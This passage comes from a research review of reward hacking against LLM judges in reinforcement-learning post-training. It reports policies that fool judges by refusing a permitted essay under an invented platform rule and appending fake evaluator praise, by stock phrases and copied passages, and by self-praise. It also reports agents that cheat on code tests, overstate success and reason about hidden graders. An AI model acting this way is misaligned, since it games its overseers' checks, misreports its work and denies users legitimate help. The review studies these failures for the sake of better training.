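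### A warning from the policy's own probabilities

Asking three leading models about every criterion is expensive. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore tried a signal that uses no judge at all:

1. The policy sees the prompt together with the rubric and writes ten answers that try to meet the criteria.
2. The researchers calculate how probable the policy finds each word of those answers when it sees the rubric, and how probable it finds them when it sees only the prompt.
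3. They average the difference between the logarithms of these probabilities.

gap = average of [log π(word | prompt) − log π(word | prompt and rubric)]

If the policy gives every word a probability of 0.5 with the rubric and 0.25 without it, the gap is log 0.25 − log 0.5, or about −0.69. A gap close to zero means the policy now writes nearly the same answers with or without the rubric.

In all four runs, the gap correlated closely with the panel's score (0.91 to 0.97) and came closest to zero within 100 steps of the panel's highest score. The training judge's reward was highest at or near the end of every run, so it gave no reason to stop earlier. Using the gap to decide when to stop would have brought a modest benefit. In the medical runs with GPT-4o-mini, stopping when the training reward peaked would have left the panel's score between 0.45 and 1.81 points out of 100 below its highest,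 depending on the size of the policy. Stopping when the gap was closest to zero would have left it at most 0.13 points below.

The signal works because the policy wrote good answers whenever it could see the rubric. In medicine, the panel gave those answers 0.75 even before the policy was trained, about twice the best score the policy reached without the rubric when trained with the weak judge. A shrinking gap therefore meant the policy was approaching a good target.

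That won't always be true, because the gap is calculated without any information about which answers are correct. The alarms in Moya and colleagues' proof have the same limitation. If following the rubric leads to bad answers, the gap can close while the policy gets worse.

### When the rubric leaves something out

Some undeserved rewards result from gaps in the rubric. The false promise, for example, got full marks because no criterion covered the shop's stock. A better judge can correct wrong verdicts, but a missing criterion has to be added to the rubric.

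To separate the two problems, Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel of three models compare the original medical model with the one trained on GPT-OSS-120B's verdicts. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubrics, but preferred the original on 78.4% when it judged without them. Its average ratings without the rubrics, on a scale from 1 to 7, show where the trained model did worse than the original.

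| Quality | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

About 90% of the weight in the rubrics went to things an answer should include, and less than 9% to avoiding errors and other faults. During training, the share of criteria met rose from 27.6% to 42.5% for things to include, but fell from 51.6% to 49.6% for faults to avoid. It rose most for safety disclaimers, such as advice to see a doctor, from 25.6% to 60.4%. The average answer grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800.

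Longer answers made more factual claims and so contained more false ones. But answers that met more of the criteria for inclusion didn't have a noticeably higher proportion of false claims, so the extra mistakes seem to have come mostly from making more claims. These are correlations, and nobody has yet trained the same policy with more penalties in the rubric to test whether that would prevent the decline.

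The overall rating fell less when training used the stronger judge. It dropped by about 1 point in medicine and 0.31 in science, compared with 2.26 and 1.65 with GPT-4o-mini.

However, the panel without the rubrics wasn't neutral. Its prompt named conciseness as one of five qualities to rate and said that a long list with several errors should score lower than a short, accurate answer, which nearly describes the trained model's faults in advance. No people compared the two models, and some patients might prefer a longer answer that covers more possibilities. The result is good evidence that the rubrics omitted qualities that affect the panel's ratings when the prompt mentions them, but the 78.4% would probably change with a different prompt.

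Whether this was reward hacking in the strict sense also depends on the prompt. The panel rated the trained model better than the original when given the rubrics, but worse without them.

### Judges that reason before they score

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) returned to Gao's method of training the judge on the reference judge's labels. Their reference judge was GPT-OSS-120B, which Mahmoud and colleagues had used as their strong training judge. It scored replies to a wide range of requests on a scale from 0 to 9, and the researchers used about 164,000 of these scores to fine-tune smaller judges from the Qwen3 family.

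Some of the judges were trained to give a score immediately. Others were trained to imitate the reasoning GPT-OSS-120B wrote before scoring, and then to match its scores through reinforcement learning. For comparison, a third group learned to reason through reinforcement learning alone. The table shows how well several of the judges agreed with GPT-OSS-120B on fixed answers, on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect agreement.

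| Training judge | Agreement | Policy's score from GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|
| 14 billion parameters, no reasoning | 87.8 | Fell late in training |
| The same, with rubrics from GPT-OSS-120B | 89.7 | Fell late in training |
| 4 billion, imitated reasoning | 85.9 | Became very high |
| 8 billion, imitated reasoning | 89.3 | Became very high |
| 4 billion, reasoning from practice alone | 85.1 | Never became high |
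| 8 billion, reasoning from practice alone | 86.0 | Never became high |

A judge's agreement with GPT-OSS-120B didn't predict how highly GPT-OSS-120B rated the policy trained with that judge. The 14-billion-parameter judge agreed with GPT-OSS-120B more often than the 4-billion-parameter judge with imitated reasoning, but only the smaller judge produced a policy that GPT-OSS-120B rated highly. The two 4-billion-parameter judges that reasoned differed in agreement by less than a point, yet their policies received very different ratings. Nearly all the policies earned almost the maximum score from their own training judges.

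Larger judges without reasoning delayed the decline but didn't prevent it. A penalty for moving away from the starting model didn't prevent it either, which matches what Gao and his co-authors found in 2022. GPT-OSS-120B rated policies higher when they were trained with judges that had learned to write about 1,000 tokens of reasoning before scoring than when the judges wrote about 40.

This need not contradict the experiment by Huang, Zeng and colleagues, in which a judge that gave its verdict without reasoning stayed very close to the reference judge throughout. That judge compared a final answer with an answer key. The judges in the newer study had no key and had to assess whole replies, which gives a policy many more ways to get a favorable verdict.

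### Refusing, inventing a rule and praising the refusal

When the judges used in training imitated GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning, GPT-OSS-120B's scores for the policies rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then very quickly. By the standards of the 2022 design, this was a success. The researchers then read the output of one policy, which had started as Llama-3.1-8B.

When a user asked for an essay of at least 350 words on habits that lead to success, this policy refused, claiming that the platform's rules didn't allow it to write text. It then wrote a line marking the end of the response, followed by a note, written as if by an evaluator, saying that the refusal was correct and well explained. After that, it made up the rule, a ban on essays, personal development plans and texts of a set length, which matched the request exactly. GPT-OSS-120B accepted the rule as real, concluded that the reply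 contained "no adversarial content" and gave it 9 out of 9.

The policy used this approach consistently in the 100 examples the researchers read. The judge's prompt already warned about replies written to manipulate the score and marked where each reply began and ended. The researchers tried several more changes to the prompt, including some aimed at this trick, but none worked.

The trick also worked on GPT-4.1, which had played no part in the experiment. GPT-4.1 is the judge in Arena-Hard, a public test that compares a model's replies with those of a fixed opponent. The Llama policy won about 90% of its creative-writing comparisons against Gemini 2.0 Flash, which put it above Gemini 2.5 and just below OpenAI's o3. It won only 39.1% of its comparisons on difficult technical requests.

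A second Llama policy, trained with a judge that compares pairs of replies, scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on the technical requests. Among other tricks, it restated the user's request with extra requirements that its own reply already met. GPT-4.1 tended to treat these requirements as the user's own, which put the opponent at a disadvantage. Policies that started from two Qwen models scored lower on this test, so the starting model matters.

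The most likely explanation is that a judge trained to reproduce GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning also reproduces its weaknesses. Many of the tricks that a policy finds to exploit the small judge will then also work on GPT-OSS-120B. The judges trained only on scores were also exploitable, but the tricks that worked on them didn't work on GPT-OSS-120B.

### Stock phrases and copied passages

Much cruder tricks can fool a judge too. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) showed that some judges accept a reply containing only a colon or a phrase that commonly begins a solution. According to Gupta and Joshi, such replies raised the average false positive rate to 80.6% for Llama-3-70B, 66.8% for Qwen2.5-72B and 14.6% for GPT-4o. When a judge with this weakness supplied the reward, 94% of the policy's outputs became "Thought Process:". The reward would have suggested an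 excellent model, but reading a few outputs would have revealed the problem.

This kind of collapse also depends on chance. In another experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, ten training runs on mathematics problems differed only in their random seed. Five collapsed, mostly into empty outputs that became fixed within about 170 steps. With only one run, the researchers would have had an even chance of missing the problem.

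A less obvious failure affects systems that retrieve documents and answer questions from them. Developers often use judges to check whether the documents support an answer, because this doesn't require a correct answer for comparison. A reply that copies a passage word for word passes this check even if it doesn't answer the question. In *Scrutinizing the Scrutinizer*, Nagori (2026) trained policies on measures of word overlap that take little compute and stand in for the judges' criteria. This is not the same as training on a judge directly, but it encourages the same behaviour.

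On PubMedQA, a set of questions about medical research with known answers, the original model was right 51% of the time and the trained policies averaged 21%, counting only answers they stated themselves. Across twelve retrained policies, those that copied more were usually less accurate. Copying lowered accuracy when it replaced an answer, whereas a policy that answered before copying still gave its answer but added a lot of unnecessary text.

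One automatic check for faithfulness also returned no score for 28% to 41% of the answers from policies that copied heavily, compared with 4% to 7% of the original model's answers. Its average therefore left out more of the answers that most needed checking. A penalty for bad formatting, a common defence against gaming, raised the rate of copying to 0.99, compared with 0.27 when Nagori only cleaned up the outputs.

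Some judges hold up well during training. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026), the judge is a language model with an added component that gives a probability for each possible verdict, and the policy, a small model, trains on those probabilities without an answer key. The paper reports that this raised the policy's score on MATH500, a mathematics test, by 4.65 points, about as much as training with the key. A control run with random rewards showed that not just any reward would have helped. On problems that the original model mostly failed, however, the judge gave the policy's answers an average 28% probability of being right, when only 17% were. The policy still improved on those problems, but less than with the key.

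### When the reference judge can be fooled too

A reference judge is more useful for detecting failure than for confirming success. If its score falls while the training reward rises, someone should find out why the two judges disagree. If both scores rise, the policy may have improved, or it may have learned something that both judges wrongly reward.

A rise in both judges' scores is stronger evidence of real improvement when the judges rarely share a weakness. Suppose 80 of 100 training runs produce real improvements and 20 produce only tricks, and the reference judge approves 76 of the 80. If its weaknesses are mostly different from the training judge's, it might approve 1 of the 20 bad runs, so 1 in 77 approved runs would be bad. If it shares the training judge's weakness in half of the bad runs, it approves 10 of them, and about 1 in 9 approved runs is bad.

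A panel of judges from several companies should help, but Kohli's nine judges counted as only about two independent votes. Tricks that a policy had learned without training against GPT-4.1 also worked on GPT-4.1. The training judge and the reference judge are especially likely to share weaknesses if one learned from the other, as in Liu and colleagues' experiment.

That experiment also weakens the evidence that GPT-OSS-120B is a reliable training judge. Mahmoud and colleagues saw no upward trend in undeserved points in runs of fewer than 500 steps, but Liu and colleagues found a way of fooling the same model whose use rose sharply only after 700 or more. The studies used different policies and prompts, and a step doesn't mean the same amount of training in both, so the longer run doesn't prove that the shorter ones would have failed if continued. Still, the lack of exploitation at step 450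 is weak evidence that there would be none at step 1,000.

A reference judge also loses value if developers keep using it to make decisions. *When the LLM Judge Is Also a System Component* makes this point about document search systems. If the same kind of model selects the training data, ranks the documents and grades the results, a high grade may only mean that the system has learned to imitate its grader, and the paper concludes that the evaluation is then no longer meaningful. Choosing the best of many training runs by the reference judge's score is a milder version of the same problem, because it favours runs that happen to exploit that judge.

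The best protection is a check that fails in different ways from a language model. Nagori could compare answers with a key. Liu and colleagues found the invented rules by reading outputs, which takes an afternoon and would also have exposed the stock opening. Gupta and Joshi mention a test that needs no second judge. Researchers reword an answer without changing its content, and if the score drops, the reward was partly for the wording. When they reworded the answers of a policy that had trained on a model's scores for its reasoning steps, 43% of the gain in reward disappeared.

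An average can hide a failure even when researchers know all the right answers. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, trained models 814 times to answer factual questions or decline when unsure. One judge rejected 11 of the 12 correct training answers about the capitals of former states. The policy trained on its verdicts declined to answer 98% of new questions of that kind, but its overall accuracy and rate of declining looked normal. By contrast, when a judge accepted a wrong answer to a single question, the policy memorised that answer and didn't apply the mistake elsewhere. Developers who check results separately for each kind of question are more likely to find such gaps.

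Open-ended replies have no answer key, so the remaining way to check a judge is to ask people. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a chat model whose first training run improved early and then collapsed as the policy exploited its reward model. Comparisons by a separate reference judge, which didn't feed into the reward, revealed the collapse. After two changes of method, the reference judge's comparisons predicted that the final model would beat a rival, GLM 5.2, 56.5% of the time, and human raters preferred it 56.3% of the time. This agreement with people is a kind of evidence that another language model can't provide, though one match doesn't validate the reference judge for every later model.

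## Experiments with planted errors and attempts at repair

When a reference judge and a training judge disagree, either may be wrong. A real judge also has many biases at once, and researchers can seldom tell when a policy began to exploit any of them. Some therefore plant a known error in the judge and count how often the policy exploits it at each training step.

### A clean judge plus a bonus

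In June 2026 Wang and colleagues, based mainly at Tsinghua University, built a training environment called CHERRL around their division of a judge's score into quality, bias and noise. Two copies of an open model, Qwen3.5-27B, read each reply. One scores it from 0 to 1 against a rubric, and the other looks for a single planted feature:

training reward = clean score + 0.5 × (1 if the feature is present, otherwise 0)

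The planted features were particular words, a fixed three-part format, warm closing phrases and praise for the reply itself. In the kettle example, a reply ending "This answer fully resolves your problem" would earn the self-praise bonus whether or not a kettle had been sent. The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter policy on each feature with two sets of prompts, one of general instructions and one of health questions.

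The policy exploited the bonus in six of the eight settings. Its training reward kept climbing while the clean score fell or stopped improving. Wang and colleagues dated the start of exploitation to the first step at which the average bonus passed about 0.1 (meaning that a fifth of replies earned it) and the feature was also common among the highest-scoring replies.

| Prompts and planted feature | Exploitation began | Odds ratio | Test score (after clean training) |
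|---|---|---|---|
| Health, warm closing | Step 68 | 1.02 | 43.2 (47.4) |
| Health, particular words | Step 91 | 0.91 | 44.4 (47.4) |
| General, particular words | Step 116 | 1.09 | 27.3 (33.3) |
| General, three-part format | Step 301 | 0.86 | 27.3 (33.3) |
| Health, self-praise | Step 460 | 0.57 | 36.1 (47.4) |
| General, self-praise | Step 478 | 0.53 | 23.7 (33.3) |

An odds ratio above 1 means the feature was more common in good replies than in others during the first 60 steps, and a ratio below 1 means it was less common. The policy generally found features with higher ratios sooner, probably because training reinforces everything in a good reply, so a feature that often appears in good replies spreads before the bonus has had much effect. Self-praise appeared more often in poor replies, so ordinary training worked against it. However, there were only six runs, and the feature with the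 highest ratio was the third to be exploited.

Wang and colleagues suspect that in the other two settings, warm closings on general instructions and the three-part format on health questions, the feature was too rare for the policy to find in time. This fits the exposure rule of Lyu and colleagues, in which a trick's initial frequency matters as well as its reward. A larger bonus also speeds up discovery. When the researchers raised it from 0.3 to 1.0, the policy began exploiting particular words on health questions at step 70 instead of step 133.

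Self-praise took the longest to appear and did the most damage. The policy scored 42.8 on HealthBench before training, 47.4 after clean training, and 36.1 after training with the self-praise bonus. A more general test could have missed some of the harm, since the health policies trained with bonuses for words or closings scored 10.5 and 10.7 on Arena-Hard, compared with 10.6 after clean training.

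The researchers know the exact size of the bonus, but the clean score still comes from a language model with its own biases. When two of the researchers scored a sample of replies, their scores differed from the clean judge's by 0.095 on average.

### One word in an arithmetic problem

Arithmetic removes that uncertainty because code can determine the right answer. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), Egashira and colleagues planted errors in a checker for arithmetic problems. According to Gupta and Joshi, a policy trained with the accurate checker got 85.6% of answers right. Accuracy fell to 0.6% when the checker also accepted wrong answers containing the word "python", and levelled off at 64.3% when it accepted wrong answers that opened with "Certainly".

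Another trigger worked only half the time, and the policy didn't exploit it. A wrong answer with that trigger earns 0.5 on average, so a policy that can usually do the sum earns more by answering correctly. Across the experiments, the loss of accuracy tracked the extra reward from a trigger multiplied by how often the policy used it at the start. This is close to Lyu and colleagues' exposure rule, which came from different tricks and judges.

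Egashira and colleagues also planted false negatives. When the checker rejected answers in English, the policy learned to answer in Chinese, and this did not harm its arithmetic.

The attempted repair was to replace the faulty checker with a perfect one on some steps. Where training had plateaued, using the perfect checker every tenth step was enough to let it improve after a delay. Preventing a collapse required using it every second step, and even then the policy still produced the trigger. Open-ended replies have no perfect checker, and using an expensive reference judge on half of all steps would remove much of the reason for using a cheap one.

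### From planted errors to unknown ones

These experiments establish cause and effect more firmly than a training run with an ordinary judge can, because the researchers changed one thing about the reward and the policy's behaviour changed in response. They also show that early results can mislead, since someone who stopped a self-praise run at step 400 would have seen little sign of exploitation.

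Experiments with planted errors can't provide an error rate or a timetable for a real judge. The CHERRL features are simple enough for a second model to recognise, and the bonus is worth half the quality scale. A real bias may be much weaker, apply only to some topics, or overlap with several others. Researchers can also plant only errors they have thought of, and few would have thought of the invented platform rule in Liu and colleagues' experiment.

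A repair that fails on a simple planted error is unlikely to be reliable on real ones, but success shows only that it handles errors of that kind. Most repairs haven't been tested even this way. Gupta and Joshi found only seven studies that tried a defence against exploitable false positives inside reinforcement learning, each on one task or a few models. They found no method shown to work against random, systematic and exploitable errors at once.

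### Scoring on a random part of the rubric

A fixed rubric rewards the same shortcuts at every training step. For example, a policy can learn to satisfy "well organised" on every question by opening with a tidy bulleted summary, whatever the summary contains. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) tried to make such shortcuts less reliable by leaving out a random 30% to 50% of the criteria each time. They scored all the answers to a prompt on the same remaining criteria so that the scores stayed comparable.

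Leaving out criteria at random doesn't change, on average, which answers training favours. Suppose two answers each beat the rest of their group by 6 points of rubric weight, one through a single criterion worth 6 and the other through six criteria worth 1 each. If each criterion has an even chance of being left out, both leads average 3 points. But the first lead is either 6 or 0, while the second is usually between 2 and 4, so training gets a steadier signal from broadly good answers than from answers that depend on one criterion. Yang, Guo and colleagues offer this as an intuition and haven't shown that it explains their results.

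They trained policies with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, Claude Sonnet 4.6, the reference judge, scored the policies' answers to separate test questions. The table gives the reference judge's scores for the 8-billion-parameter policy, with all of the criteria and with half of them left out.

| Field and reward | Best score | Average, steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine, full rubric | 31.2 | 28.2 |
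| Medicine, half left out | 31.5 | 30.1 |
| Science, full rubric | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| Science, half left out | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropout slowed the decline but did not stop it. In science, the reference score fell 21.5 points from its peak with the full rubric and 16.4 points with dropout. Stopping the full-rubric run at its peak would have preserved more quality than dropout did late in training. However, a developer needs a reference judge to find that peak, and the one used here cost about 20 times as much per word as the training judge.

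Near-duplicate criteria weaken the method, because if two criteria test the same thing and each has a 50% chance of being left out, both are left out only 25% of the time. Leaving out similar criteria together raised the reference score by a further 0.8 to 2.8 points. Giving more weight to the criteria that best separated the answers did worse than leaving the full rubric unchanged, perhaps because it concentrated the reward on the criteria the policy was learning to exploit.

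Chance could explain some of these differences, since the researchers ran nearly every setting only once. They repeated one setting, a 4-billion-parameter policy on medical questions. The two runs with half of the criteria left out averaged 26.2 and 23.1, while the run with the full rubric averaged 23.2. The larger gains in science are harder to attribute to chance. Even so, dropout can't help with a quality that no criterion mentions.

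### Attacking a rubric before training

A missing criterion is easier to notice when somebody produces a bad answer that gets full marks. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, automated this search:

1. A language model writes an answer that meets every criterion but has a serious defect.
2. A judge confirms that the answer gets full marks, and a separate quality check confirms the defect.
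3. A language model revises the rubric.
4. The revision stands only if the bad answer now loses marks and a reviewing model finds the other criteria intact.
5. The process repeats for up to seven rounds, or until three in a row bring no accepted change.

In one of their examples, the question asks for the capital of France and the original rubric checks only for Paris. An answer that says Paris but places it in Asia gets full marks until the rubric is revised to check the location. In the kettle shop, an attack that makes a false promise could reveal that no criterion mentions stock.

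Accuracy at picking the better of two answers, averaged over nine test sets, was 77.1% with the revised rubrics, compared with 74.0% for the best rival method and 70.1% for rubrics that a model wrote in one attempt. The number of criteria hardly grew, so the gain didn't come from longer checklists. Accuracy was only 71.7% when the attacking model described possible defects instead of writing out the bad answer.

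Yang, Zhang and colleagues then trained three policies on rubrics from each method. Their own rubrics gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons, including all those that corrected for length or style. This is only indirect evidence of less reward hacking, because a better rubric can also improve a policy by describing good answers more fully. In the main experiments, the same language model attacked, checked and repaired the rubrics. A defect it fails to detect will survive every round, and if it wrongly flags a good feature as a defect, the revised rubric may penalise that feature.

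A developer can harden the judge in a similar way. Gupta and Joshi describe researchers who fine-tuned a judge to reject the short, meaningless outputs it had wrongly accepted. Over ten training runs, the average number of false positives fell from 655 to 42, and the fine-tuning prevented all eight collapses previously seen across two sets of problems. But a new search found other outputs that the hardened judges accepted between 8.75% and 31% of the time.

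### Questions that have no honest answer

Some rubrics require an answer that the evidence can't support. *ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) collects 169 tasks to expose this fault. One task is to give a single definite probability that ivermectin prevents certain COVID-19 outcomes, based on supplied medical evidence. That evidence includes no trials of preventing infection, so an honest answer explains that the evidence gives no such probability. A Claude Sonnet model wrote a rubric that awarded full credit for "0.0%", treating the absence of trials as proof of no effect. Under that rubric, an answer of 0.0% scored 100 out of 100, while the honest answer scored 36.

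In the main test, a model writes a rubric from the question and evidence without being told that the task is impossible. Claude Opus 5 reads the rubric and writes an answer meant to score as high as possible, and a smaller Claude model scores that answer alongside an honest one. Opus 5 then compares the high-scoring answer with a written account of what the evidence permits. The rubric counts as exploited if the answer conflicts with that account and scores at least as high as the honest one.

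Across 150 tasks, this happened to between 8% and 26% of the rubrics, depending on which of eleven models wrote them. On 45 tasks chosen because earlier rubrics had often failed on them, the range was 36% to 98%. Rubrics based directly on the written account were never exploited on those 45 tasks, but this is less impressive than it sounds because the same account was also used to define violations.

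Detailed criteria didn't always help. A generic rubric that rewarded a decisive, well-cited answer was exploited on 64% of the hard tasks, and seven of the eleven models wrote rubrics that were exploited at least as often. Qin and colleagues suggest that a specific criterion, such as "state the threshold", can give an attacker a plan to follow. When they told three of the models to write rubrics that reward faithful use of the evidence, the exploitation rates fell from 36% to 22%, from 42% to 36% and from 67% to 49%.

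The measured rate of exploitation depends heavily on which model checks for violations. With the same 45 rubrics, answers and scores, the rate was 33.3% when Opus 5 did the checking, 66.7% with Gemini 3.8 Flash and 75.6% with GPT-5.6 Sol. A developer can use such a test to find bad rubrics, but its percentage doesn't measure the chance that training will go wrong.

An attacker who reads the rubric is also a harsher test than ordinary selection. In the test without an attacker, a model that couldn't see the rubric wrote five answers to each of 18 tasks. In five tasks, none of the answers was honest, but in the other 13, the top-scoring answer was always honest. Training a policy would be a test somewhere between these two, since the policy may never see the rubric but adapts to its scores for hundreds of steps. Qin and colleagues didn't run that test.

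### More judges and less drift

Using several judges should reduce the reward for a trick that fools only some of them. If a reply's reward is the average of three verdicts, a worthless trick that fools one judge gets a third of a point. Like the trigger that worked half the time, it loses to honest attempts that succeed more than a third of the time. A trick that fools all three still gets the full reward, and Kohli's results suggest that judges often share weaknesses. A developer can instead require every judge to accept a reply, but then a good reply loses its reward if any judge mistakenly rejects it.

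Gupta and Joshi report that a method that adjusts for what judges have in common beat majority voting on most tests and blocked two known tricks. In Kohli's experiments, more elaborate ways of combining verdicts closed at most 11% of the gap to independent judges. Neither study trained a policy on the combined verdicts. Researchers have more experience with groups of reward models. Yang, Guo and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Eisenstein and colleagues whose title says that such groups "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

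Another common safeguard is the penalty for drifting from the starting model. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, give the standard result for a policy that has fully adapted to a reward R under such a penalty:

final probability of a reply ∝ starting probability × exp(R / β)

A larger β means a stronger penalty. Suppose ordinary replies score 0.6, and a worthless trick that makes up 1% of replies scores 1. The trick grows to about 36% of replies with β = 0.1, but only to about 1.5% with β = 1. Because the formula contains only the score and the starting probability, the penalty would limit the 1% just as much if they were excellent replies that deserved their score of 1.

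The penalty therefore limits both the damage and the improvement. According to Gupta and Joshi, it can also lower final accuracy when the judge's errors are random, because the policy settles at a level that depends on the error rates, no matter how long it trains. Some of Liu and colleagues' policies exploited their judges despite the penalty, so it is not a reliable defence.

### An agent that reads the logs

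Researchers can also look for exploitation in the training records. Wang and colleagues built an agent, a language model with tools for reading files and running code, and gave it the prompts, replies, rubrics and training scores from the six exploited CHERRL runs. It couldn't see the clean scores or the planted bonus. The agent compared early replies with late ones, guessed at a shortcut, measured how often the shortcut appeared at different steps, and narrowed down when it began to spread.

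The best version dated the start of exploitation to within 16 steps in five of the six runs. It was 82 steps late in the sixth, where a three-part format spread so gradually that its start is hard to define. Each search cost about five cents. A simpler monitor, which looked at samples from 16 steps without comparing them, missed the exploitation in three of the six runs. Most replies look acceptable on their own, and the pattern emerges only over time.

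This doesn't contradict Moya and colleagues' proof that the judge's verdicts and the training record can't reveal every case of exploitation, because the agent adds its own view of what a good reply looks like. It will miss shortcuts that it, like the judge, mistakes for quality, and the planted ones left unusually clear traces in the text. Wang and colleagues also tested it only on runs where exploitation had occurred, so they don't know how often it would raise false alarms on healthy runs, which also change a policy's style.

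The agent sometimes identified when a problem appeared but misdescribed it. One version identified when the self-praise on health questions appeared, to within a single step, but labelled it a fixed format. A developer who acted on that label would penalise the format and leave the self-praise in place.

### When a repair moves the exploitation

A repair can do harm even when the diagnosis is accurate. Lamparth and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model against a reward model and subtracted points for every token (word fragment) in a reply, a common way to discourage long replies. They ran the training four times at each of three penalty strengths, including zero. At the strongest setting, the average reply shrank from 204 tokens to 170, as intended. However, the trained model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84 while its accuracy on factual questions from TriviaQA fell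 from 0.56 to 0.41. Its accuracy on a multiple-choice test didn't change.

The runs without the length penalty kept the original model's confidence and accuracy, so the length penalty caused the change. A penalty on drift, applied throughout, didn't prevent it. Lamparth and colleagues call the effect reward bias substitution, meaning that when a repair blocks one way of earning undeserved reward, training shifts towards another. Expressing doubt takes extra words, and reward models tend to favour confident replies, so leaving out doubt can both reduce the length penalty and raise the reward model's score. Some of the accuracy may have been lost simply because shorter replies leave less room to work towards an answer.

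A test on fixed answers can easily miss such a shift. In another experiment, Lamparth and colleagues applied a published correction for length to five reward models. The average correlation between length and score across a whole set of answers fell from 0.316 to 0.037. But among answers to the same prompt, the four most advanced models now gave higher scores to shorter ones, and in three of them this correlation was stronger than the original one with length. The correlation among answers to the same prompt is the one that matters, because those are the answers that training compares.

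They also prove that scores computed on test answers are not enough to predict how training will end, even for someone who knows the true quality of each answer. They construct four starting policies for which training ends differently, although the reward, the repair, the test answers and every score computed on them are the same. To tell the outcomes apart, researchers have to train a policy with and without the repair and compare their outputs.

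| True quality after the repair | Other unwanted features unchanged | Another unwanted feature changed |
|---|---|---|
| Higher | Success | Improvement with a side effect |
| The same | No effect | Substitution |
| Lower | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

Lamparth and colleagues recommend testing a repair by training at least two different starting models with each version of the reward and tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy. Using each version to choose the best of many answers is an alternative that takes less compute than training. None of the 30 published repairs they reviewed had enough evidence to establish a clean success. Twelve were shown to improve a policy's replies, but their papers did not report the effect on a stated list of other unwanted features.

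Their test would catch the familiar substitutions, but it covers only the features on the list and needs some measure of true quality. An answer key can provide that measure for factual questions, but people or another judge must assess whether an apology is sincere. Researchers could run a stricter trial with CHERRL by planting bonuses for two features, removing one partway through training and checking whether the other spreads faster. Wang and colleagues planted only one bonus in each run and left combinations for later work.

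## What has been observed in models trained at AI companies

A company training a large model doesn't know in advance which errors its rewards contain. It uses many tasks and several kinds of reward at once, and may notice an error only when the model starts behaving oddly. Most published cases concern programming, where companies usually grade the work with automatic tests, so these cases provide less evidence about judges of vague aims.

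### Cheating on tests of code

*The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) reviews much of this record for MIRI, which campaigns to halt the development of superintelligent AI and so has some reason to stress alarming cases. Most of the recent cases involve software agents and the tests that check their work. The coding company Cursor had a model review 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at programming tasks, and the reviewing model classified 63% of the successes as coming from looking up a known solution. The evaluator METR reported that GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal a task's secret tests. In July 2026, OpenAI models attacked the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and benchmarks, apparently to cheat on tests.

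The rate at which agents cheat on code tests can't be used to estimate how often they fool judges, because an agent cheats on tests by exploiting a gap in a program but fools a judge by writing something convincing. Two of the findings in the review are more relevant to judges. Transluce, a research group, examined real coding sessions for agents that overstated their success or weakened the checks on their work, and classed nearly 2% of the sessions as severe. A false report of success could fool a judge as easily as a user. Anthropic found in 2025 that a model that learned to cheat on code also became more likely to deceive people and sabotage safety research. Training on human feedback then removed this behaviour from casual chats but not from more complex tasks.

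Rogero also reports mixed evidence on whether more capable models cheat more. Cursor found that they generally do, except for OpenAI's models. Another benchmark showed the same pattern, except for Anthropic's models, and on a third, more capable models cheated less. Rogero is less careful in describing OpenAI's research on o3, one of its reasoning models. The review says o3 "highly and increasingly favored the grading algorithm", but the researchers tested unfinished versions without safety training, and the trend was weak on some tasks.

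### Notes about an unseen grader

Many models now write out their reasoning before they act, and some of that reasoning is about how someone will score the result. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, a report on the model's testing, includes several examples from early in training. In one, the model had to add a post to a business's scheduling tool. Nothing in the task mentioned grading, but the model listed what "the grader" would probably check: a discount code, a link and the absence of hashtags. In another, the user wanted a lesson to go live on a date that had already passed. The model guessed that the grader's clock might show an earlier date, and didn't ask the user about it.

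Anthropic was concerned that the model, at this stage, seemed to prioritize appearing to succeed over succeeding. It found no clear cases of such explicit reasoning in the finished model, which also made fewer misleading claims about its work than earlier models.

OpenAI examined the same habit in o3 in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (March 2026). It uses "metagaming" to mean reasoning about scoring or oversight that lies outside the story of a task, as when a player in a tabletop game uses knowledge that the character wouldn't have. The researchers tracked o3 during part of its capability training, before any safety training. On alignment tests, the share of runs in which the model wrote that it might be in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%. Metagaming more broadly also rose on ability tests. Longer reasoning doesn't explain the increase, because in at least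 one test metagaming became more common while the reasoning stayed about the same length.

The model talked more about reward during training but didn't successfully cheat more often, and such cheating stayed very rare as far as the researchers could observe. In a test where the model could hide power-seeking answers from a safety board, it increasingly wrote about what would earn reward, but its rate of misconduct ended close to where it began.

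The released o3 had been through safety training, and metagaming had changed differently across tests. On an impossible coding task, metagaming fell only from 62.1% to 58.3%. On a test where a high score would stop the model's deployment, metagaming rose from 23.5% to 54.5% and misconduct from 1.7% to 10.8%. On a test that tempts the model to falsify records, metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7% and misconduct from 95.2% to 0.7%. OpenAI couldn't yet tell whether this last change meant that the model had learned to behave well for better reasons or had only stopped writing about oversight.

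Metagaming was rare in ordinary use. Reviewers confirmed it in about 0.01% of sampled internal coding conversations at OpenAI and 0.03% of sampled ChatGPT turns.

### Awareness that never reaches the text

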